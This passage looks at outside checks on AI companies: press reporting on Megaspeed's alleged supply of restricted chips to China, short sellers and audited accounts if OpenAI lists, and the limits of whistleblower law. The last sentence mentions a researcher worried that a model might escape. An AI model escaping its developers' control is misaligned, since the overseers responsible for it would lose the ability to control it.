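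The Megaspeed affair shows that journalists can still expose an AI company's troubles before officials act. The company already faced accusations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to the *Times*, US Commerce Department agents had investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department placed Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies on 23 November, more than three weeks after the first article.

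Some AI developers may soon attract short sellers. In August *The Business Times* described OpenAI as heading for a stock-market listing. Listed companies have to publish audited accounts, which would give outsiders something like the filings in which James Chanos found Enron's weak returns. These accounts would help them detect exaggerated revenue or false claims about what a product can do.

It would help less with an unsafe model, because a dangerous product can sell well until it causes an accident, as Morton Thiokol's boosters did. Listing would also protect a company's employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act when they report fraud, but a researcher worried only that a model might escape would still have to rely on the state laws.
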